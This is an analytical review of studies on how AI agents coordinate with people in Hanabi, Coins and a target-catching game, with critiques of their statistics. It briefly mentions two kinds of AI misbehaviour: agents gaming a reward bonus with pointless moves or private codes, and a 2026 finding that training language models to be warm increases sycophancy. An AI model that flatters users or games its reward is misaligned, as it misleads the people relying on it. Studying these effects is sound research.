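*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "grounded information" for the literal content of a hint. Its method first trains an agent that relies only on this content, then adds implied meanings one level at a time.

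The agent learns a policy π₁ while assuming that all past moves came from a fixed policy π₀ and that all future moves will come from π₁. It values an action a, given what it has seen so far (τ), as

Q(a | τ) = E[ return from taking a and then following π₁ ]

The average runs over the hidden cards that would be likely if π₀ had made every earlier move. At the first level, π₀ picks moves at random. A random player has no reason for giving a particular hint, so the agent learns only the hint's literal content. But the agent assumes that its partner will use information well from now on, so it still learns to give helpful hints.

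At the second level, the first-level policy replaces π₀. The agent now interprets earlier moves as those of a partner who shares useful facts. If that partner avoids a move that looked good, the agent infers that the partner can see a reason to avoid it. Each further level repeats this step.

Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ for a fixed setting of how sharply the agent favours better actions. In theory, separate training runs therefore produce the same agent, which ordinary self-play does not guarantee.

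They illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light, which costs nothing but has no fixed meaning, or pay 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Agents trained in self-play use the light. Between copies this earns 10 points, but about half of the separately trained pairs have opposite codes and lose 10. Off-belief learning pays to remove the barrier and earns 5 points with either kind of partner. (Alice and Bob can also stop early for a small reward.)

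In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues tested the agents with copies of themselves, with agents from other training runs and with a "Clone Bot" that imitates recorded human play. The table gives average scores under strict scoring.

| Agent | Copy of itself | Other runs | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
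| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play and the level 4 agent score about the same in self-play and differ by two points in cross-play. When paired with Clone Bot, which imitates human play, the level 4 agent scores almost twice as much as Other-Play. The level 1 agent knows both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. Higher-level agents play more cards based on what their partner's behaviour implies, and level 4 comes closest to Clone Bot in this respect.

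Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with stronger imitations of human players in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained a network on 101,096 two-player games from an online platform, then improved it with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from human play. With these human proxies, the level 4 agent averaged 21.04 points and Other-Play averaged 13.91. Other-Play's median was 19, so its typical game went fairly well, but a large minority of very bad games lowered its mean.

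Lucas and Allen, by contrast, found that off-belief learning did comparatively poorly with agents trained by other algorithms. An agent can thus do poorly with other machines but well with partners that play like people. This may partly explain why inter-algorithm cross-play did not predict the ratings in the 2025 study. Human proxies seem more relevant as a test, but Dizdarević and colleagues note that they still need validating in games with people. The recorded players also shared a family of conventions that many novices don't know. A proxy also produces only a score, and scores in the 2025 study predicted people's ratings only weakly, even when the partners were real people.

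### Seven agents and about four hundred ratings

The predictors in the 2025 study are not directly comparable. Instantaneous coordination, action entropy and cross-play are properties of an agent, so they are the same for everyone who played with it. Each takes only seven values when the random agent is excluded. The score of a human-AI pair, however, varies from person to person.

An agent-level predictor cannot explain why two people rated the same agent differently. At most, it can explain the variation between agents. If that were 15% of the total variation, a predictor that explained 11% of the total would have explained most of what it could.

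The pair's score is a noisy measure of the agent because it comes from only three games, and the shuffle and the person's skill affect every result. A fairer comparison would average each agent's scores across all its human partners and correlate that average with the ratings. The correlation could be higher or lower than 0.203. Without it, the study shows that a person's own score only weakly predicts their rating, but not that scores are a worse guide to agents than entropy is.

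The p-values are a more serious problem. They are about what one would get by treating every rating as independent, with roughly 480 ratings in total and 407 without the random agent. With 407 independent ratings, any correlation above about 0.10 is significant. But for a property of the agents, the relevant sample size is closer to seven. With seven agents, the correlation between the property and the agents' average ratings has to exceed 0.75 to be significant.

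The published figures aren't enough to determine whether action entropy would pass that test. Averaging the ratings for each agent removes most of the disagreement between people, which raises the correlation from 0.301 to roughly 0.301 divided by the square root of the share of rating variation that lies between agents. That share must be at least 11%, because instantaneous coordination accounts for that much. At 12%, the correlation would be 0.87, which passes, but at 20% it would be 0.67, which fails.

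Each person also gave two ratings, and someone who is generous to one agent is probably generous to the other. A mixed-effects model with separate terms for participants and agents would account for both kinds of dependence. The same issue arises in tests without people. Wolski and colleagues point out that researchers commonly pair every training run with every other and treat the pairings as independent, even though a few weak runs can lower many of the results.

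Seven agents are also too few to test many predictors at once, since a few may correlate with the ratings by chance. Siu and colleagues fitted a parabola to instantaneous coordination, and a curve with three adjustable coefficients can pass close to seven points even when the underlying relationship is weak. Instantaneous coordination ranked above action entropy, but this is weak evidence that it predicts ratings better, because the two correlations are similar and the measures are closely related.

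The choice of agents matters for the same reason. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a Hanabi agent that stays close to a policy learned from human games, and reports two large experiments in which it did better with people than a common alternative. This agent was not in the pool because its makers had not released it. Including it would have been a useful test of whether people simply like partners who play as people do. Siu and colleagues also added some agents late, so differences between earlier and later participants may have affected the comparison.

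### A steep slope from rare mistakes

Siu and colleagues estimate that the teamwork rating drops by 9 points, a quarter of the scale, for each additional percentage point of dominated discards. But the rate ranges only from 0 to 0.5% among the non-random agents, so the data support a difference of at most about 4.5 points. At that slope, an agent with a rate of 4% would lose 36 points, the entire scale, so the relationship must flatten somewhere, but the study cannot show where. The slope quoted for another type of dominated move was estimated with the random agent included, so the two slopes are not comparable.

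These discards are also so rare that people can hardly have been reacting to them. The games between people that Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged 65 turns, or about 33 per player. If the percentage refers to all of an agent's moves, the worst non-random agent made such a discard about once in six games, and roughly half of the people who played four games with it would never have seen one. The rate may instead indicate something broader about how the agent plays, such as how well it uses information about its cards. The button presses could help identify what people were reacting to, since they show which moves bothered people in the games they played.

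The paper gives the rating's range as 0 to 35, but six items coded from 0 to 6 add up to a maximum of 36. This is probably a slip, in which case the correlations are unaffected because they do not depend on the stated maximum. If one item was really coded differently, it would count for slightly less than the others, which would matter to anyone repeating the study.

### Turning the predictors into a training reward

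Siu and colleagues suggest that their correlations could help developers design rewards for training agents that work with people. In the simplest version, the agent would maximise

R′ = R + λM

where R is the task reward, M is a measure such as instantaneous coordination, and λ sets how much the measure counts. There is a precedent for something close to this. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that received an extra reward for having a causal influence on each other's actions. They earned more together than strong alternatives that often failed to learn at all. Those experiments measured collective reward among agents, so they show that such a bonus can help training but not that people would like the result.

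A correlation across existing agents is weak evidence that a measure would work as a reward, because training changes how the measure relates to everything else. The seven non-random agents had all been designed or trained to play Hanabi, so their varied moves were mostly sensible. An agent rewarded for variety can earn that reward with pointless moves, and if λ is large enough it will start to resemble the random agent that the main analysis left out. An agent rewarded for instantaneous coordination could develop a private code with its training partner, the problem that Other-Play and off-belief learning were meant to solve.

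Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning, and a moderate one can be useful. Wolski and colleagues found that the higher of two settings consistently improved Other-Play's self-play performance in Yokai. But this is not evidence that people want more variety, because the bonus encourages an agent to keep trying alternatives in each situation while it learns, whereas the 2025 study measured the variety of a finished agent's moves over whole games.

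Penalising dominated discards is safer, because avoiding them rarely does any harm. But it would probably achieve little, because the task reward already discourages these moves and capable agents seldom make them.

The direct test would be to train several agents with the same algorithm, varying only λ, and have people rate them without knowing which is which. If the ratings rose with λ, that would justify including the measure in the reward. The test would also separate the effect of entropy from the effects of the other differences among the eight agents.

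Using a single reward would still mean assuming that people want roughly the same thing from a partner. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent whose behaviour people can adjust themselves. The developer then does not need one measure that represents everyone's preferences, but the person has to know what to ask for.

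## The Coins study of warmth, competence and the choice to keep a partner

The eight Hanabi agents of the 2025 study differed in many ways at once, so it was hard to tell what people were responding to. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2024, first presented at a conference in 2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske trained their agents with one algorithm and varied only two settings. Across three experiments, 501 people played the game Coins with these agents and rated how warm and competent the agents seemed. The ratings were a better predictor of which agents people preferred than the points they had earned. In the third experiment, the ratings also predicted who kept their partner for another paid round.

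### Coins as a social dilemma

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) credits the Coins game to Lerer and Peysakhovich. Two players, each with their own colour, move around a small grid where coins in both colours appear at random. A player earns 1 point for stepping on any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

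Suppose there is a blue coin next to Red and a red coin next to Blue. Each player can take the nearby coin or leave it. If a player leaves it, the owner of that colour collects it.

| | Blue leaves the red coin | Blue takes the red coin |
|---|---|---|
| Red leaves the blue coin | Red 1, Blue 1 | Red −2, Blue 2 |
| Red takes the blue coin | Red 2, Blue −2 | Red −1, Blue −1 |

Whatever Blue does, Red gains 1 point by taking the blue coin, and Blue loses 3. Blue has the same incentive to take Red's coin, but if both do this, both end up worse off than if they had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. *JaxMARL* (2023) notes that two players who ignore colour can expect to score zero.

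Both partners in Overcooked and Hanabi receive the same points, but each player in Coins has their own score, which can rise because cooperation has failed. For example, in a round with 14 coins, seven of each colour, each player gets 7 points if both collect only their own colour. If the person takes all 14 coins while the agent stands still, the person's score doubles to 14 and the agent gets −14.

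The pair's total distinguishes these two rounds, falling from 14 to 0, but it is also 0 if both players take whichever coin is nearest or if neither moves. McKee and colleagues compared people's ratings with the participant's own score, which measures how well the person did and is a weaker measure of how the agent behaved.

Researchers still use several versions of the game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a nine-cell grid and 16-step episodes, whereas McKee and colleagues used an 11 × 11 room and 300-step rounds lasting one minute. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.

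### Warmth and competence

*Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) reviews long-standing findings in social psychology that people judge one another on two main dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth concerns perceived intent and covers traits such as friendliness, helpfulness and trustworthiness. Competence concerns perceived ability and covers traits such as intelligence, skill and efficacy. A person may seem high on one and low on the other, as when a clumsy friend seems warm but not competent.

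People also judge machines on warmth and competence. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies in which people saw AI systems as warmer when the systems' interests aligned with human interests, and as more competent when the systems operated without human oversight. In Coins, researchers can vary that alignment by changing how an agent behaves.

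In the Coins experiments, participants rated their partner on four words after each round, using five-point scales. McKee and colleagues averaged "warm" and "well-intentioned" into a warmth score, and "competent" and "intelligent" into a competence score. These two-item scales had reliabilities between 0.85 and 0.93, which implies correlations of about 0.74 to 0.87 between the paired items. People also rated the same agent fairly consistently from round to round, but each agent kept its colour throughout a session, so some of that consistency may come from people remembering their earlier answers.

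Neither dimension is the same as cooperativity, although both correlate with questionnaire measures of perceived cooperativity.

### Four agents from two settings

The first setting determines how much an agent values the other player's points. During training, the agent maximises

U = r_self cos θ + r_other sin θ

where r_self is its own reward, r_other is the other player's and θ is an angle that McKee and colleagues call social value orientation. At θ = 0° the agent values only its own points. At θ = 45° it gives both players' points a weight of about 0.71. Taking the other player's coin is then worth 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71 to the agent, whereas a selfish agent values it at +1.

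All agents trained in self-play for 50 million steps. The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid the other player's coins, and their combined score stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they avoided most of the other player's.

The second setting, a "trembling hand", makes an agent clumsy. After training, McKee and colleagues gave half of the agents a 0.5 probability of replacing each action with a random one. The two settings produced four agents, one for each pairing of selfish or prosocial with steady or trembling.

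In the first experiment, people rated the prosocial agents' warmth at 3.52 on average and the selfish agents' at 1.75. They rated the steady agents' competence at 3.53 and the trembling agents' at 3.00. The agents had no face or voice and exchanged no messages with the participants, so people inferred good or bad intent from how a coloured square moved.

The settings also had unintended effects. People rated trembling agents as slightly warmer than steady ones, perhaps because trembling makes a selfish agent take fewer coins. They also rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial ones (3.42 against 3.10).

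### Predicting stated preferences

Study 1 had 101 participants, recruited online in the United States. Each played 12 rounds, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents per point. After every second round, they indicated on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred, so each person compared all six pairs of agents. The screen showed only the three most recent coin collections and no running total.

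Study 2 repeated this with 99 people but gave both players 2 more points for every coin either of them collected. Taking a coin of one's own colour now gave 3 points to the collector and 2 to the other player, and taking one of the other colour gave 3 and 0. Nobody could lose points, but an individual still earned more by grabbing coins than by holding back. Each point was worth 2 cents to participants.

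McKee and colleagues then compared models that predicted the preferences from one of three things: which agents the person was comparing, the difference in the person's own scores, or the differences in perceived warmth and competence. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each parameter. A lower AIC is better. R² measures how much of the variation a model explains. The table also includes Study 3, which concerned a different kind of preference and used a different version of R², so its figures are comparable only with each other.

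| Predictor | Study 1: AIC, R² | Study 2: AIC, R² | Study 3: AIC, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agents | 1661.9, 0.362 | 1608.7, 0.403 | 372.5, 0.188 |
| Participant's own score | 1697.2, 0.363 | 2049.4, 0.214 | 390.5, 0.101 |
| Warmth and competence | 1611.2, 0.436 | 1510.4, 0.496 | 356.2, 0.242 |

Perceived warmth and competence together gave the best fit every time. In Study 1, each point by which a participant rated one agent warmer than the other multiplied the odds in that agent's favour by 2.23. For someone otherwise indifferent, a one-point difference would move the expected answer from the midpoint of 3 to about 3.8.

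Another model combined all three predictors to test whether the perceptions added anything beyond the points earned. The next table gives the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation change in each predictor, with 95% intervals. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Predictor | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | 3.02 (2.54–3.60) | 5.56 (4.74–6.74) | 2.27 (1.65–3.16) |
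| Own score | 2.13 (1.82–2.50) | 1.50 (1.31–1.71) | 1.47 (1.09–1.98) |
| Perceived competence | 0.85 (0.75–0.96) | 0.80 (0.70–0.91) | not significant |

Warmth had the largest effect in each study, but score also mattered. The gap between the two effects was widest in Study 2, probably in part because the new payoffs made the score noisier. These payoffs raised people's scores by 27.3 points, at 2 points per coin, which implies that the two players together collected about 14 coins a round.

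The number of coins that appear is partly random. If each player collects only their own colour, this randomness gives the person's score a standard deviation of about 2.6 points under the original payoffs and 9.5 under the new ones. Losing one of their own coins to the agent leaves the person 3 points worse off under either set of payoffs, so the score in Study 2 was a much noisier measure of the partner's behaviour. In both studies, people could see only recent collections, so they did not know their exact score.

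In Studies 1 and 2, people slightly preferred agents they thought less competent, although McKee and colleagues had expected the opposite. One explanation is that a skilled partner with opposed interests does more damage, which fits people's preference for the trembling selfish agent over the steady one. The researchers also suspect that their instructions made the game seem competitive, so that people took selfishness for skill. The finding may not apply to games with a fully shared score, since people in the 2021 Hanabi study preferred the agent they thought played better.

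Participants' comments show that they understood the dilemma. One was furious with a selfish agent because "we both could have benefited by collecting our own colors." The prosocial agents made some people feel guilty, and one admitted, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy." A high score with a prosocial agent may therefore partly reflect the person exploiting it. Exploitation may also partly explain people's preferences, since these agents had not learned to retaliate and someone might like a partner who is easy to exploit.

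### Keeping the partner or playing alone

In Study 3, participants made a decision instead of stating a preference. Each of 301 new participants played one round with a randomly chosen agent, under the same payoffs as in Study 2, and then rated the agent. They learned only afterwards that there would be a second round, which they could play with the same agent or alone. Each person played with only one agent because a long series of partners might have tired them, or the order of the agents might have affected their choices.

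People who only state a preference may give the answer they think the researchers want. In Study 3, the choice determined what happened next and could affect the participant's bonus, so people had a reason to choose what they really wanted. They could also reject an agent outright, which the first two studies did not allow.

Perceived warmth again predicted the decision, with each extra point of warmth multiplying the odds of keeping the partner by 2.10. Perceived competence had no significant effect. A person's score also predicted the choice, with each point scored raising the odds by 6%. In the model based on score alone, someone who had earned about 31 points was equally likely to keep or leave the partner.

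Expected earnings could have produced much of this pattern. Assume again that players collect 14 coins in a round, and that solo rounds had the same coins and rewards. If both players take only their own colour, each earns 7 × 3 + 7 × 2 = 35 points. If both ignore colour and collect equal numbers, each can expect 28. A person playing alone earns 3 points per coin and harms nobody, so ten or eleven coins bring 30 or 33 points. Someone who expected to collect that many would earn the most by keeping a cooperative partner and leaving a selfish one.

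Controlling for the first round's score removes only part of this explanation. That score depended a lot on luck, and a participant who had watched the agent pass by their coins could predict the next round more accurately than they could from the score alone. Warmth ratings may partly reflect that prediction. However, the difference between 35 and 28 points was only 14 cents at Study 2's rate, so some people may have given up money to avoid an unpleasant partner or not bothered to work out which choice paid best.

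Boredom is a weaker explanation. If most people had kept the agent simply for company, nearly everyone would have stayed, but the published fit statistics imply that either 42% or 58% did. Boredom would also apply equally to all four agents, unless some were more entertaining than others. Other motives could depend on the agent, since a participant might stay with a selfish one to get even or with a prosocial one to take its coins. Asking participants to explain their choice and recording whose coins they took in the second round would both help to separate these motives.

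Partner choice also depends on the alternative. Someone who would rather play with a selfish agent than alone might still leave it for a better agent, but Study 3 did not offer that option. It therefore measured whether people preferred an agent to playing alone, which is more like deciding whether to use an AI system than deciding which one to use.

### Whether warmth causes the preference

The researchers chose the agents' settings and assigned partners at random, so the experiments show that training an agent to value the other player's points changes how people see it and how willing they are to play with it. They do not show that the first change causes the second. An agent that takes someone's coins may seem cold and also lower that person's score, and the person could leave only because of the score.

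General liking may also have influenced both the ratings and the choice. Each participant gave the ratings and made the choice within minutes, after the same round. A participant who enjoyed the game, or was in a good mood, might rate the agent as warm and also want to continue. Answering questions about warmth just before the choice could also have made people think about warmth when choosing.

Competence did not predict preferences in the same direction as warmth, so a simple halo effect, in which liking raises every rating equally, cannot explain all the results. But warmth is much closer to liking than competence is. Fiske and colleagues use "liking" to describe warmth and "respecting" to describe competence. Saying that people prefer partners they find warm may therefore be close to saying that they prefer partners they like.

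McKee and colleagues scored people's descriptions of the agents with software that counts positive and negative words. In all three studies, people who had rated an agent as warm described it more positively. But the same people gave the ratings and wrote the descriptions, and a general liking for an agent would affect both, so the descriptions can't show whether the warmth ratings measure more than that liking.

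In Study 1, knowing which agents a participant was comparing gave an R² of 0.362, and the participant's ratings of the agents gave 0.436. The ratings predict better partly because they reflect differences between people who met the same agents. Some of those differences come from how the rounds went, and some may come from mood. Researchers could separate the two by having other people watch recordings of the games and rate the agents' warmth. If these onlookers' ratings predicted the players' choices, the players' mood could not explain that.

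Experiments that vary warmth directly give better evidence of a causal effect. *The effect of virtual agent warmth on human-agent negotiation* (2019) had people negotiate with two versions of the same agent that displayed different levels of warmth. Outcomes did not differ between the versions, so this comes close to the missing test. People were more satisfied with the warmer version and more willing to negotiate with it again.

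*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleśkiewicz, 2026) varied the warmth and competence of human and AI partners in a trust game with 400 people. Participants trusted the AI partners less than the human ones, especially when the AI partners' warmth was low. Both experiments make it more plausible that warmth affected choices in Coins, but neither shows how large that effect was. A direct test could give everyone the same agent and tell half of them that its designers had trained it to share. Any difference in how often the two groups kept the agent would then come from their beliefs about it.

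Even if warmth causes people to keep a partner, training for it may not make an agent more cooperative. In Coins, the prosocial agents seemed warm because they gave up points to spare the other player, but a language model can seem warm through its wording alone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to respond more warmly and found that their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

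## A target game in which people explained their choice of partner

McKee and colleagues controlled two settings of their Coins agents, but the agents learned their behaviour in training. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2025) instead wrote their agents' rules by hand. People played a target-catching game with two of the five agents, chose the one they preferred and explained why. The peer-reviewed version, *Human–AI collaboration* (2026), adds a second experiment.

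### The game

A person and an agent each move a square around a circular area and catch targets that cross it in straight lines. When the person clicks on a target, the game steers their square to the best point for intercepting it. Targets are worth between 0 and 15 points, and low values are more common. Coloured markers show which target each player is pursuing. Each round lasts three minutes, and the players try to get the highest possible team score.

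The researchers allowed at most 5 targets in the area at once (low density) or at most 15 (high density). At low density, the players often want the same target. When someone catches a target, the game keeps tracking its path out of sight and releases a new one only when the old one would have reached the edge. Catching targets faster therefore doesn't make more appear, and the researchers could express every score as a share of the points available.

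Unlike in Overcooked, every catch is credited to one player, and the screen shows each player's points as well as the total. The separate scores still don't measure how much an agent helps, because an agent that grabs a target just before the person reaches it raises its own score but adds nothing to the team's.

### Five scripted agents

All five agents use the same planner, which compares every sequence of up to three catches and picks the most valuable, giving later catches less weight. An agent changes its plan only if the new one is at least 20% better. Mayer and colleagues chose this threshold because people in pilot studies found agents with lower thresholds erratic.

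| Agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans for the most points and takes no account of what the person is pursuing |
| Omit | Like Ignorant, but leaves alone the person's current target and any others the person will catch on the way |
| Divide | Like Omit, but considers only targets it can catch in the half of the area away from the person |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing a new target, for about as long as the person has recently been pausing |
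| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets |

Ignorant and Omit differ by one rule, and so do Omit and each of the last three agents. If people consistently prefer Omit to Ignorant, the rule that separates them is the cause, whereas a preference between SmartBot and Other-Play couldn't be attributed to any single difference between them. But Omit both takes fewer of the person's targets and leaves the person more points, and the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which of these effects mattered to people.

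The first experiment had 287 participants, all living in the United States, who each received a fixed $5. Each participant played with the same two agents at both densities, but the agents changed colour in between, so participants had little reason to think they were the same ones. After the two rounds at each density, participants rated both agents on eight seven-point items, chose one and explained the choice. The choice did not affect whom they played with next, so it was a stated preference. Five agents form ten pairs, so about 29 people compared each pair.

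### Team scores and Bayes factors

Ignorant scored more points than any other agent at both densities, and people scored the fewest when they played with it. At low density, teams with Ignorant still had the highest total, closely followed by teams with Omit. At high density, teams with Omit were slightly ahead.

Mayer and colleagues report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors:

BF = P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is none)

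They count Bayes factors above 3 as moderate evidence of an effect, above 10 as strong evidence, and below 1/3 as evidence that there is none. A Bayes factor above 100 means that the data are more than 100 times as likely if the effect exists as if it does not. It does not measure the size of the effect, and the odds that the effect is real also depend on how plausible it was beforehand. Someone who put the odds at 20 to 1 against the effect should move to 5 to 1 in favour after a Bayes factor of 100.

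At low density, people scored more with the other agents than with Ignorant (Bayes factor above 100). At high density, the Bayes factor for a difference in team score between Omit and Ignorant was between 0.4 and 1, which is inconclusive. Mayer and colleagues write that Omit's teams did as well as Ignorant's and sometimes better, which may be right, but this result does not establish it.

### Which agents people chose

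The table shows how often people chose each agent when it was one of their two.

| Agent | Low density | High density |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

Performance and preference differed most clearly for Ignorant, whose teams scored at or near the top even though about four in five people chose the other agent. Omit did well on both measures, so there was no general trade-off between them.

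People's opinions of Bottom-Feeder changed with target density. Of the people who compared it with Omit at both densities, 56% chose Bottom-Feeder at low density and only 16% at high density. When targets are scarce, the two agents behave almost identically, because few targets remain once the person's are excluded. When targets are plentiful, Bottom-Feeder skips valuable ones to chase low-value ones. At high density, people rated it less competent than every other agent, including Ignorant, even though they scored the most points when playing with it. Ratings therefore depend on the setting, and testing at only one density would have given a misleading picture of both Bottom-Feeder and Divide.

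### Predicting the choices

To find out what lay behind the choices, Mayer and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of choosing agent X over agent Y depend on the differences between them:

log [ P(choose X) / P(choose Y) ] = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + … + βₙ(Xₙ − Yₙ)

X₁ and Y₁ are the two agents' values on one predictor, such as the number of "steals" (targets the agent caught after the person had started pursuing them). The weight β₁ measures how much that predictor matters, and β₀ captures any tendency to favour the agent that came first. The researchers fitted one version to measurements from the game and another to the ratings. The Bayes factors in the table, which Mayer and colleagues give in an appendix, compare models with and without a given predictor.

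| Predictor | BF, low density | BF, high density |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Agent's score | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Gap between the two scores | 7.1 | 272 |
| Steals by the agent | 8,102 | 2.5 |
| Crossings of the players' paths | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "The bot and I were a team." | 7,407 | 1.4 |
| "The bot was competent." | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| "I understood the bot's intentions." | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| "The bot understood my intentions." | 5.0 | 42 |
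| "I contributed more to the team's performance." | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| "The bot was easy to play with." | 0.9 | 291 |
| "The bot was fun to play with." | 1.1 | about 240,000 |
| "The bot and I had a similar playing style." | 5,292 | 28 |

People tended to reject agents that stole targets or produced a wide gap between the scores. Mayer and colleagues conclude that neither player's score drove the choices, but the Bayes factors are too close to 1 to settle the question. The model can also barely separate the effects of the two scores and the gap between them, because whenever the agent is ahead, the gap equals the agent's score minus the person's.

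The game measurements correctly predicted 62% of the choices held back from the fitting, while the ratings predicted 84% at low density and 81% at high density. Always guessing the more popular agent in each pair would have been right about 70% of the time, based on the published shares, though this figure is slightly too high because it comes from the same choices it predicts. The game measurements therefore did not capture something about the agents that mattered to people. As in the Coins study, the ratings also reflect differences between people who met the same agents, and calling an agent "fun to play with" is close to stating a preference for it.

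The second experiment tested whether filling in the questionnaire first had influenced people's choices, which the Coins study had left unclear. Its 93 new participants answered the questionnaire before choosing at one density and after choosing at the other. The ratings predicted 78% of choices when the questionnaire came first and 79% when it came after, so the order made little difference.

The second experiment also offered a $2 bonus to people whose total team score was in the top half of their group. People chose Omit more often than in the first experiment (74% against 64%) and Divide less often (42% against 59%). Mayer and colleagues suggest that the money drew people towards agents that were both considerate and high-scoring. They report a Bayes factor above 100 for the change in Omit's share, which seems too high. The two shares come from roughly 75 and 230 choices, and a ten-point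 difference between samples of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The bonus also gave people a reason to play well but not to choose the higher-scoring agent, since their choice still did not affect their next partner.

### A meaningful share of the work

Mayer and colleagues conclude that people prefer agents that let them contribute meaningfully to the team. Their main evidence is the effect of the score gap, along with signs that people minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) gives the idea some theoretical support. It argues that a sense of teamwork depends both on what the AI contributes and on people feeling that they are active members who invest in the team.

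The comparison between Omit and Delay is a more direct test of whether people mainly wanted a larger share of the points, and it suggests they did not. The two agents differ only in Delay's pauses, which Mayer and colleagues added to bring the agent's performance closer to the person's. At low density, people scored more with Delay than with any other agent, yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit chose Omit. At high density, 65% did. The groups were small, but if a larger share was people's main aim, most should have chosen Delay. Answers to the item about contributing more than the agent did not clearly predict choices either, although someone who wants an equal share would not necessarily want to contribute more.

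The evidence better supports a narrower preference, that people want a partner to leave alone work that they themselves have already started. Omit differs from Ignorant only in this respect, and people chose it over Ignorant 82% of the time at low density and 71% at high density. They also seem to want the partner to do something useful elsewhere, which would explain why Bottom-Feeder lost support when there were many valuable targets that it ignored. The score gap may also matter, but the screen displayed both scores throughout, which encouraged people to compare them. Hiding the individual scores would show how much of the effect depends on that display.

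### What people wrote

Participants had to write at least a few words about each choice. One who preferred Omit explained that "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target". Another wrote that they felt less crowded because Divide stayed mostly in a different part of the area. A third said that Ignorant seemed to be competing with them and kept changing direction to chase the highest-value targets.

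A high score for "the bot understood my intentions" doesn't show what the agent did to earn it. These comments describe specific behaviour. The one about Omit, for example, describes the agent visibly giving up a target after the person had chosen it, which a developer could keep or remove.

The agents follow known rules, so a reader can also check the comments against the code. The remark about Divide describes its rule quite accurately. However, the person who complained about Ignorant praised Bottom-Feeder for "holding down an area", and Bottom-Feeder has no rule that keeps it in one area. It may have happened to stay in one area during that round, or the person may have seen a plan that didn't exist. The comment is still good evidence of how the agent came across, but an agent designed to hold down an area would be different from Bottom-Feeder.

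The published version includes four example comments, none from anyone who chose Ignorant. People chose Ignorant about 50 times across the two densities, and their reasons would be especially useful. Perhaps they cared more about the score, or enjoyed the competition. The four comments show some of the reasons people had, but not how common each one was.

Mayer and colleagues therefore also sorted the answers into categories that they could count. Four raters marked each comment as positive or negative and summarised its description of the agent in a word or short phrase. Software merged similar terms, and people checked the result. Three raters then assigned the terms to the eight questionnaire items. Most comments concerned teamwork, and those about Ignorant mostly described a bad teammate. Few mentioned ease, fun or a similar playing style, although ratings of all three predicted choices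 in at least one density.

One explanation is that people mention only what stands out most. Another is that "it was fun" hardly explains a preference, so people asked for a reason describe what made the game fun. People may also have taken their wording from the questionnaire, since its first item was about being a team and people in the first experiment had just answered it. Coding the second experiment's comments separately for the two orders would test this last explanation.

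### How far to trust the explanations

Coding is only useful if different people would code the same comment in the same way. The three raters who assigned terms to items had an intraclass correlation of 0.868, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is high, but it doesn't show whether another team would have reduced the comments to the same terms in the first place, and that earlier step discards the most information. For example, a comment that praised an agent's speed and complained about its steals would have counted as only positive or only negative. The intraclass correlation is also designed for numerical ratings. When raters sort terms into categories, researchers more often use a measure such as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

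Using the questionnaire items as categories allowed the comments to be compared with the ratings, but it kept the coding from revealing themes the questionnaire had missed. Finding such themes is one of the main reasons to collect free text. Coders could instead draw up categories from some of the comments and then apply them independently to the rest, without knowing which agent each comment was about.

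Even perfect coding would show only the reasons people gave for their choices. In the second experiment, people tended to pick the agent they had played with last if they chose straight after the games, and the first agent if the questionnaire came in between. Few people would think to mention this influence, and someone affected by it could still sincerely explain their choice in terms of teamwork. The comments about getting out of the way are more convincing evidence of a cause, because people also chose Omit over Ignorant, and the two agents differ only in that rule.

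## Questionnaires in Overcooked studies from 2021 to 2026

Mayer and colleagues wrote their agents' rules by hand, so they knew exactly how any two agents differed. Researchers who test agents with people in Overcooked usually compare whole training methods instead, and they ask their questions after very short games. In most of the five studies described here, four in Overcooked and one in a similar cooking game, the best-scoring agent was also among the best liked. In the 2025 study, however, people gave their highest ratings to agents that scored lower.

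### Fictitious Co-Play

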